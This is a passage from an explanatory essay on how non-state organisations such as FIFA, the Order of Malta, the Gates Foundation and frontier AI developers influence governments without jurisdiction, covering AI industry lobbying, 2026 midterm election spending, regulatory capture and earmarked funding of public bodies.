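# Political influence without jurisdiction: how non-state organisations shape government decisions, and how frontier AI developers can be governed

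## Power, authority and jurisdiction

A non-state actor is an organisation that acts in politics but is neither a state nor part of one. Examples include companies, charitable foundations, sports federations and campaign groups. They cannot pass laws or send police to enforce them, but some change what governments do. Jessica Mathews argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1997 that multinational companies, campaign groups and universities were gaining influence over international affairs, although states still predominated. Gordon LaForge's *Big Tech's Foreign Policy Takeover* (2025) extends her argument to large technology companies.

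Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, are among the newest non-state organisations that influence government decisions. It is hard to discuss how much their influence should worry anyone, and what governments can do about it, without distinguishing between having legal power over people, being able to influence what they do, and having them accept what you say. Ordinary speech often treats these as the same thing.

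### Jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is the legal power to make binding rules, judge cases under them and enforce them. A state may hold one of these powers over a person or company without holding the others, so lawyers treat them separately. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014) calls the three powers jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce.

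Prescribing means making the rule, as California did in 2025 with SB 53, a law on frontier AI. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Adjudicating means hearing a case, and a court can lack this power over a company even when the claimants appear before it. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), people sued a multinational in the United States over wrongs that one of its foreign subsidiaries had allegedly committed entirely overseas. The Supreme Court held that American courts could not hear such a claim against a company that was not "essentially at home" where it was sued.

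Enforcing means compelling compliance with a law or judgment, and geography matters most here. A state's rules can apply well beyond the territory where it can enforce them. The United States may seize assets on its own soil, even to satisfy a foreign court's judgment. It may not seize property abroad, even if American law governed the conduct and an American court properly heard the case. Its police also may not make arrests in another country without that country's consent.

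A company or a sports federation has none of these powers. It can expel a member or cancel a contract, but it has to go to a state's court if the other side refuses to pay.

An organisation with no territory or jurisdiction of its own is still subject to the jurisdiction of at least one state. Every company has a place of incorporation, and nearly every one has offices, staff and bank accounts. The American Society of International Law explains that the United States treats a corporation as its national based on where it is incorporated, where it mainly does business, or both. A state may regulate its nationals anywhere in the world. It can also apply its rules to foreign companies if what they do abroad has substantial effects inside its borders, a principle Judge Learned Hand called "settled law" in 1945.

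### Power and authority

Power is the ability to change what others do or can do, whether or not one has a right to do so. It does not depend on their goodwill. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* puts political power "completely in the realm of threats and offers". That covers most cases, but an organisation can also change what a government is able to do without threatening or offering anything, for instance by building something first.

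Authority is power that others accept as a reason to comply without being forced or paid. Philosophers have studied it mainly in states. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes the usual view, on which a state has de facto authority when people generally obey its rules because many of them, or at least its officials, think it has the right to rule. Thomas Hobbes and the legal theorist John Austin thought this belief was unnecessary, and that a ruler has authority if he keeps order, backs his commands with sanctions and is obeyed by most people. The disagreement makes little practical difference for states, since a state that people accept usually has police as well, but it matters a lot for an organisation with no police. Without acceptance, such an organisation has only money, threats and control over things that others need.

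One way to distinguish authority from related kinds of influence is to ask whether the person complying would also have followed a different instruction. If a national football association applies a new offside rule because the international federation issued it, without asking whether the rule is an improvement, the association is treating the federation as an authority. If the association applies the rule for fear of losing its place in the World Cup, the federation is using power. If the association applies the rule because it has studied it and likes it, the federation is exercising neither authority nor power. Real decisions mix all of these reasons, and outsiders often can't tell how much each one mattered.

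Expertise differs from the authority to give commands because it gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does, rather than a reason to do something. An official who accepts an AI company's account of what its model can do is deferring to the company's expertise without obeying it. Still, if only the company is in a position to know, the official's belief may determine the policy.

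Legitimacy, the right to rule or to shape public decisions, is distinct from both power and authority. People can obey an organisation that lacks this right or ignore one that has it. The distinction is easy to miss because social scientists in the tradition of Max Weber often call authority "legitimate" when they mean only that people accept it.

### Two kinds of private authority

Political scientists call the authority of non-state actors private authority. In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), Jessica Green tries to measure it in a study of environmental rules and separates two forms. Private bodies have delegated authority when states hand them a task, and entrepreneurial authority when they write rules themselves and then get others to adopt them.

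Green's *Private Rules, Public Goods*, in The Regulatory Review, compares an example of each from climate policy. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, states delegated the checking of carbon offset projects to private firms. A buyer can count the emission cuts from these projects against its own emissions. By contrast, two non-governmental organisations wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards for corporate emissions, and no treaty required anyone to use it. Companies used it anyway, and by the time Green wrote, more than 90% of the firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were reporting their emissions using private accounting standards.

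Green attributes the difference to what powerful states wanted. Large emitters, including the United States, Canada and Australia, favoured a market in offsets, and the UN climate secretariat was available to supervise the private checkers, so delegation came quickly. On emissions trading more broadly, similar states disagreed for years, future rules were uncertain, and private organisations wrote their own. Green argues that delegation generally needs agreement among powerful states and a capable international body to supervise, and that entrepreneurs are more likely to appear where these are missing.

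Earlier research relied on a few famous cases, such as bond-rating agencies, and so couldn't show how common such arrangements were. Green therefore drew a random sample of 152 multilateral environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002 and looked for delegation to non-state actors. She found it throughout, but on a small scale and mostly for implementing treaties. States kept the private actors they enlisted under close control. A second dataset covered private environmental rules since 1950. These, by contrast, were growing fast in number when the book appeared, and most were less than two decades old.

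How steady delegation has been depends on whether one counts whole treaties or the individual tasks within them. A later article, *Transnational delegation in global environmental governance* (Green, 2018), counted tasks and found very different patterns. Delegation to non-state actors was still rare, but it had grown over time and was more likely in complex treaties and those with a secretariat. *Protecting Sovereignty, Protecting the Planet* (Green and Colgan, 2013) found that states delegate monitoring and implementation, which take little control away from them, and seldom delegate rule-making or enforcement. That finding mainly concerns international organisations, but states seem unlikely to delegate more readily to private firms.

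These numbers stop in 2002, cover one field, and count only treaties, so they miss whatever governments delegate under their own domestic laws. Green's concept is also looser than the philosophers'. One of her opening examples is Walmart, which requires suppliers to meet its sustainability standards or lose its business. Suppliers who comply for that reason are responding to a threat, so by the distinction above Walmart is exercising power, however good the standards are. Green is consistent, since she says that entrepreneurs win adoption through pressure and material benefits as well as persuasion. But a high adoption rate alone doesn't show that anyone has accepted a private body's right to set rules.

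Her main result holds despite this, and it is evidence against the common view that private actors govern only where states are absent. States were present in both cases. In one, they chose and supervised their agents. In the other, private rules supplemented public ones and, in a few instances, became the basis for them.

### Three awkward cases

The Sovereign Order of Malta is a Catholic order, about nine centuries old, that runs hospitals and disaster relief. It has held no territory since Napoleon expelled it from Malta in 1798, but it has diplomatic relations with 113 countries and the European Union, and permanent observer status at the United Nations, according to its *Humanitarian Diplomacy*. Its embassies help it import medical equipment and get protected access in a crisis. This recognition doesn't give it jurisdiction. Its ambassadors can ask governments for help, but without territory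 the order has nowhere to enforce laws on outsiders who don't consent. It is about as close to being a state as an organisation can be without governing a population, and it belongs in the class.

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, looks formally similar but, strictly speaking, falls outside the class because it also governs Vatican City. It has full jurisdiction over that territory of about half a square kilometre, where it makes law, runs courts and keeps police. The Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026) records relations with 184 states, the European Union and the Order of Malta. In 2025 the Holy See signed an agreement with Italy about a solar installation on farmland and another with the state of Berlin about a theological institute.

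The Holy See's influence elsewhere owes very little to its half square kilometre of territory. When Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI in May 2026, no other government was legally required to do anything. A Catholic minister might follow it because they accept the Pope's authority, and a secular minister might find the argument good or notice that voters did. Jurisdiction is always over particular people in particular places, and the Holy See has no more jurisdiction in Berlin than a charity does.

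Standards bodies are harder to classify. Suppose a private association of engineers writes a technical standard and a legislature then passes a statute requiring everyone to follow it. The standard now binds people who never agreed to it, but only because of the statute. The legislature can repeal the statute, the state's courts hear the cases, and the association can't fine anybody. In Green's terms, the rule began as entrepreneurial and later gained a delegation. In *Blurred Lines*, Green (2016) found multiple interactions of this general kind between private rules on carbon offsets and public regulation.

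The classification is less clear if a statute requires compliance with an association's standard, including any later revisions. Each revision then changes the law without a vote in the legislature, which gives the association something very like the power to prescribe. The association still can't judge or enforce, and the legislature can take the power back, so it seems right to keep such bodies in the class of organisations that have influence without jurisdiction. But how firmly they belong there depends on whether legislators read the revisions.

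### Frontier AI developers

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta also trains models near that level, and Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download and run. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the frontier laboratories, also counts Microsoft among them.

The list of leading developers changes every year, so legislators define them by numerical thresholds instead of by name. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January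 2027, shares some key definitions with the Californian law and lets a new state office write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A count of operations is definite, but it tracks capability only loosely. A company that learned to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing could fall outside the definition while staying at the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

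Frontier AI developers plainly meet the formal test, since none is a state and none can make law, unlike the East India Company, which had an army and ruled territory. Simon Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives the best short case that they also change public decisions enough to belong beside foundations and federations. He argues that a small number of private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, and that these are among the most consequential choices in the field. He points to the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. In it the states committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with international law, but merely "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

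Chesterman is right not to dismiss the power of states. They can close markets and cut off supplies, and American export controls on advanced chips have limited who can get the computing power needed to train a frontier model. The companies have a great deal of power over what gets built, but they have no jurisdiction over anyone and are fully subject to the jurisdiction of the few countries where they keep their people and machines. LaForge's description of big technology companies as "on par with nation-states" fits only their power over what gets built.

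Chesterman describes international responses to AI as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding. Green found private actors writing rules in similar conditions, so her theory of authority suggests that AI developers may write rules for themselves, though nobody has tested the theory on AI.

In one respect, frontier AI developers are also harder to govern than most other non-state organisations that influence governments, because they are often the ones the government is trying to regulate. A health ministry rarely tries to regulate a foundation that pays for vaccinations. An AI developer may be advising the government on the rules while selling it the product they cover.

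Organisations without jurisdiction influence government decisions in four main ways. They can apply pressure by lobbying officials, spending on elections or threatening to move their business elsewhere. They can fund public programmes and steer them by choosing what to pay for. They can create dependence by supplying something that a government needs and cannot replace quickly. Or they can act quickly, before any rule exists, so that their products are already in use by the time regulators respond.

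## Pressing governments through lobbying, election money and threats to leave

Pressure is the most familiar of these routes. An organisation that lobbies a minister or pays for attack advertisements leaves the decision with the official but tries to change what the official knows or fears. The AI industry's campaign of 2025 and 2026 is a useful test of whether enough money makes pressure work. AI companies and their investors spent heavily, partly against each other, and lost some of their most expensive races.

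### How pressure works

An organisation has to reach officials before it can persuade them, and officials have little time. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying in the United States, explains that a meeting matters mainly because it can lead to influence over how members of Congress draft a bill and amend it in committee. Members tend to give their time to people who can offer something in return. They most need electoral support and useful information about policy.

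AI developers usually know best what their models can do and what testing them costs. Lobbyists who share this information honestly can improve a bill, but they can also choose which facts to present. In an interview for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer described witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who gave Congress real expertise mixed with points that suited the company. The staffer found this difficult because the same people offered both in the same hearing.

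Donors can use election money to help candidates who already agree with them. They can also use it to help defeat a candidate who doesn't, hoping that other legislators will notice. If those legislators do notice, spending against one candidate can change the votes of others whose elections the donors never spent money on.

An organisation can also attach a condition to something a government wants, such as a factory or a football tournament. The government has reason to give way if it believes the organisation would really withdraw and expects to lose more from the withdrawal than from conceding. Leaving a large market is expensive, so officials are often right to doubt threats to leave.

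### FIFA and Brazil's stadium beer ban

FIFA, the federation that governs world football, chose Brazil in 2007 to host the 2014 World Cup. Brazil had banned alcohol at football matches in 2003 to reduce violence between fans, but the brewer of Budweiser was a World Cup sponsor and expected to sell beer in the stadiums. In January 2012 FIFA's general secretary, Jérôme Valcke, went to Brazil and said that the right to sell beer had to be in the law and was "something we won't negotiate". Brazil's health minister wanted Congress to keep the ban. Congress instead passed a General World Cup Law that suspended the federal ban for the tournament, and President Dilma Rousseff signed it in June 2012.

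Brazil's Congress was responding to FIFA's power as the only supplier of World Cups. Election money and expert information played little part, and Congress was not deferring to FIFA's authority over the rules of football, which doesn't extend to public health.

It is less clear that a threat persuaded Brazil. FIFA would have suffered badly if it had tried to move the tournament with two and a half years to go. But Brazil's government had signed guarantees when it bid, including promises to pass the laws the event required, so Valcke could present his demand as a request that Brazil keep its word. By 2012 the government was also spending heavily on stadiums. FIFA probably had the most leverage years earlier, when countries were still competing to host and each had a reason to promise whatever FIFA asked.

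Events in Qatar in 2022 fit this reading. Two days before the opening match, the Qatari authorities stopped beer sales around the stadiums, although FIFA had the same sponsor and much the same interest in allowing them. By then FIFA could no longer move the tournament, and it accepted the decision.

Technology companies have had similarly mixed results. In February 2021 Facebook removed news from its Australian service in protest at a bill that would make it pay publishers, and within a week the government agreed to amend the bill. Facebook's owner, Meta, began blocking news in Canada in August 2023 after the country passed a comparable law, but Canada kept the law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

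Governments may also make concessions before any company threatens them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. The paper lists economic coercion of governments as an industry tactic, but the researchers restricted the category to explicit threats after two of them disagreed about a borderline case. This makes the category easier to apply but leaves out concessions that officials make in advance.

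If a law applies to everyone who sells in a market, moving an office does little to escape it. An AI developer would also have to give up its customers there, so a threat to leave is more believable from a company with few customers in that market, whose departure also matters less.

### The AI industry's money in the 2026 elections

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. The Center campaigns for stricter rules on money in politics. Some recipients were super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Others were "dark money" groups, which spend on politics without disclosing their donors.

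Most of the campaign ran through two opposed networks. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The group wanted light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. The industry argues that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, as Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

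Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, launched some months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic is a significant backer. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and that the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it spend none of the money on elections. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

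The $180 million total therefore combines money from donors who were trying to defeat each other's candidates. It also counts donations, which can be much larger than spending. According to a count Stan cites, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Stan also reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

The largest fight came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost even though Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future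 removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

After that the networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy. A small gift to a near-certain winner can buy or reward loyalty, and it raises the share of endorsed candidates who win. In 2024 a cryptocurrency group that used this strategy endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom had at least a 90% chance of winning before it spent anything.

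White, who runs a tracker of technology companies' political spending, also found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by 4 November. Most of the super PAC money in those twelve races came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone. The table lists the nine races in which AI groups spent money.

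| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future network: $4.1 million to $4.8 million (counts differ) for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |
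| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson, Republican | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall, Republican | Marshall lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
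| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican. You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel, Democrat, in his primary | Rutinel won |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, promoted AI in its Kansas advertisement and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate AI for their own benefit. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules. Groups that favoured stronger rules did somewhat better than Leading the Future in these races, but there were too few races, and the sums spent were too different, for this to mean much.

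### Lobbying in Washington

Federal lobbying costs the companies far less. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, gives these totals for the first half of 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
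| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, a record for them, and Anthropic alone spent more than the chip maker Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a further jump across the AI industry that quarter. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) puts spending by a wider group of eleven technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million between January and March.

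Andreessen's $25 million gift to Leading the Future was more than four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in half a year. This doesn't show that election money matters more, because lobbying is cheap. It consists mostly of salaries, and a company needs only a few people who know the right staffers. The federal totals also leave out lobbying in the states, whose legislatures have passed the main American laws on frontier AI.

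### Does the money get results?

Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". For that to be true of AI companies, they must spend a lot, the spending must get them a hearing or friendlier legislators, and this must change government decisions in the way they want. The companies do spend a lot, though some of the money supports opposing goals. The other conditions are harder to check.

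Comparing donations with votes can mislead in either direction. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes votes look bought when they aren't. But donors may also concentrate on politicians who lean against them. Money could then be changing votes even though the recipients still support the donors less than average. When a threat alone works, there is no spending to measure. One review of campaign finance research found that more than three-quarters of it was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions.

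*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoided the problem with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party. It asked each office to meet about a dozen local members of the group to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All the proposed visitors had given money to political campaigns. The group called them donors in a random third of the emails and constituents in the rest. The emails were otherwise the same, and the group did not say in any of them which politicians had received the money.

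| Who agreed to meet | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The member or any senior staffer | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were barely more likely to get a meeting, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But they were much more likely to meet someone senior. A member or chief of staff agreed to meet in 8 of the 64 offices that heard about donors, compared with 3 of the other 127. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but its exact size is uncertain because the numbers are small. The staff may also have taken the word "donor" as a sign that the group was serious about the bill, and reacted to that more than to the prospect of money.

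Local government may work differently. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, ran an experiment with freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. The two results are compatible, because a municipality must by law answer such a request whoever sends it, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet.

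Kalla and Broockman's experiment provides almost no evidence about whether access changes decisions. Only nine of the legislators later co-sponsored the bill, in equal proportions in the two groups, and some of them had never answered the emails. The House never voted on the bill. There is good evidence that being a donor helps people meet senior people in Congress, but much less about what happens after the meeting.

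The AI industry's spending didn't drown out the public in the midterms, at least on data centres, despite Campaign Legal Center's fears. Leading the Future lost the general-election race it spent most on, in South Carolina, to Annie Andrews, who had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

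The results are still a poor measure of what the money did. Most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. Nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the spending. Spending on a losing campaign could also deter other legislators. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and the election results wouldn't show that effect. But the threat loses some of its force when well-funded groups keep losing, as White argues about the cryptocurrency industry, whose influence in Congress depends heavily on lawmakers being afraid of it.

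The companies have a mixed record of getting the decisions they want. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a provision that would have blocked state AI laws, and none of the main federal bills on frontier AI now before Congress would override stronger state rules. But President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws, much as Leading the Future's donors wanted. Campaign Legal Center treats the administration's policies as a return on the industry's gifts, which included millions of dollars for Trump's inauguration. However, the administration already disliked regulation and might have adopted the same policies without the gifts.

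New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Companies then pressed the governor for changes, and the version she signed in December lowered that maximum to $1 million. Their lobbying may not have caused the reduction, since she also wanted the law to resemble California's. But one would expect such a reduction if pressure works best on details that few voters follow, and election spending did worst where voters had strong opinions.

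### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry over the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation: a concentrated industry has more resources than the general public and more at stake in each rule, so over time the rules move towards what the industry prefers. The risk is greater where technology changes fast and companies know much more than regulators, as they do in AI.

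The economist George Stigler, who founded the modern theory of regulatory capture in 1971, worried mainly about established companies that use strict regulation to keep out competitors. Critics of Anthropic's support for AI rules often accuse it of this. Leading the Future's programme would be the opposite kind of capture, in which companies get rules that are too weak. Judging either accusation requires an independent idea of what good rules would look like.

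Wei and colleagues build that requirement into their definition, which counts a policy as captured only if it is against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Most were Americans from government, universities and campaign groups, and none then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no common standard for recognising a captured policy. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that shut out competitors.

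The experts mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence in 15 interviews, meaning that companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider, for instance by arguing that regulation would help China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important. The interviews took place before Leading the Future existed, so that number would probably be higher today. The other answers suggest that election money, though easy to count, may not be the industry's main source of influence.

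Birhane and colleagues tried to catalogue a wider range of industry tactics, and listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and knowledge. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most frequent category was evasion of the law, which campaign finance reform would not address. This category includes disregarding privacy and copyright rules and interpreting them in strained ways.

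The researchers say that their count of 249 does not measure how much capture there is. Twenty-five of the 100 articles came from a collection of articles about capture that experts had assembled, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, so the totals depend heavily on which articles are included. The mechanisms are also hard to identify consistently. Two readers working separately chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

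The two teams also count different things. Birhane and colleagues record lobbying as a mechanism of capture wherever it appears, while Wei and colleagues don't count it as capture if it leads to a good rule or to nothing. The stricter definition seems better, because a term that covers every conversation between a company and an official doesn't help anyone identify the ones to worry about. Birhane and colleagues' longer list is still useful for deciding where to look for capture, but their counts aren't enough to support their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

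### Rules on lobbying and election money

Lobbying registers make some of this pressure visible. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists report every quarter on their clients, their spending and the issues they worked on. They don't have to report which officials they met, and someone whose lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their working time for a client doesn't have to register. The European Commission does publish its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that high-level Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. Most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would do much to curb industry influence, though one thought publishing meetings would help slightly.

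Super PACs must name their donors, but a named donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. A super PAC's spending can also be hard to trace. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

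Coordination rules exist because a super PAC that plans its advertisements with a candidate is in effect giving the candidate money, and the law limits such gifts. Campaigns have found ways around these rules, such as posting video footage and preferred messages on a public website, where any super PAC can pick them up without talking to the campaign. Enforcement is also weak, because the Federal Election Commission needs four votes to act and no party may hold more than three of its six seats. Campaign Legal Center wants tighter rules and better enforcement.

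Revolving-door limits apply to people who move between government and industry. Former US senators may not lobby Congress for two years, and former House members for one, but they can advise a company's lobbyists immediately. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Governments need people who understand AI, and longer bans would deter some of them from joining because they couldn't go back to industry. Waiting periods also do nothing about officials who keep a financial interest while in office, as happened in four of the ten revolving-door cases that Birhane and colleagues found. Requiring officials to sell their shares would be more effective in those cases.

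All of these rules affect political speech to some degree, and in the United States the constitutional objection to them is serious. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that limits on campaign spending restrict speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) it held that corporations may spend without limit on elections if they act independently of candidates. The doctrine rests on a reasonable fear that politicians who can limit election spending will use that power to protect themselves. A cap would also apply to both sides, so it would have stopped Public First from spending $15 million to defend Bores as well as stopping Leading the Future from attacking him.

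The objection is weakest against disclosure, which leaves people free to spend as they like. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules. Anonymity protects some donors from harassment, and the Court shielded a civil rights organisation's membership lists for that reason in 1958. But the risk of harassment is a better argument for keeping a $50 donor anonymous than for keeping a $25 million donor anonymous.

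Defenders of spending limits usually reply that unlimited money gives rich people and companies far more say than everyone else. In *Buckley*, the US Supreme Court rejected this as a reason for limiting speech. Canada's Supreme Court accepted the argument in 2004 when it upheld caps on election advertising by outside groups, so a country can protect free speech and still limit election spending.

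Kalla and Broockman's experiment shows that donors can gain access to legislators they haven't donated to. They present their results as a reason to worry about the US Supreme Court's decisions, but the finding doesn't contradict the Court's legal reasoning, because the majority in *Citizens United* had already written that access is not corruption. The finding matters to people who think unequal access is wrong in itself.

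Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the framework that allows unlimited election spending. That would require a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Supreme Court. Congress could close many disclosure gaps with an ordinary law.

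## Paying for public programmes

Laws on lobbying and election spending mostly don't apply to a donor who offers to pay for a public programme. Such a donor may never ask an official to change a policy. A health agency that accepts $20 million for malaria will hire malaria staff and run malaria projects, and will probably be glad to. But over some years, a few large donors can change what a public body works on without anyone voting for the change.

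The best-documented case is the Gates Foundation's funding of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. AI developers and their owners have promised sums that could exceed anything the foundation has given WHO, but they have paid out only a small part.

### How a minority donor can set priorities

Earmarked funding is money that a donor gives to a public body for a purpose the donor chooses. Earmarking alone doesn't always raise spending on that purpose by the full amount donated. An agency that had planned to spend $12 million of its own on malaria can accept $20 million for malaria and move the $12 million elsewhere, so malaria spending rises by only $8 million. Donors can prevent this with a matching condition, which requires the recipient to contribute its own money.

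Suppose an agency has $100 million a year. Salaries, buildings and legal duties take $85 million, which leaves $15 million it can spend as it likes. It has no plans to spend any of this on malaria. A donor offers $20 million for malaria. In the stricter version of the offer, the agency must add one dollar for every two from the donor.

| $ million | No donor | Earmarked gift | Earmarked gift with matching |
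|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Malaria | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Agency's own priorities | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Donor's share of the whole budget | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Share of discretionary spending that follows the donor's choice | 0% | 57% | 86% |

The donor pays for a sixth of the budget and decides most of the discretionary spending. The agency could refuse the matching offer, but if it accepts, it gives up $10 million of its own projects and gets $30 million of malaria work. It should therefore accept if it thinks a dollar spent on malaria does more than a third as much good as a dollar spent on its own priorities. An agency could sensibly accept every such offer and end up with a programme very different from the one it would have chosen.

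A donor can also pay for the information that officials use to set priorities. The Gates Foundation is the main funder of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which estimates how many people die of each disease in each country. Health ministries use these estimates widely. The funding doesn't mean that the foundation dictates the estimates. They attribute most deaths to heart disease, cancer and other non-communicable diseases, which the foundation hardly funds at WHO.

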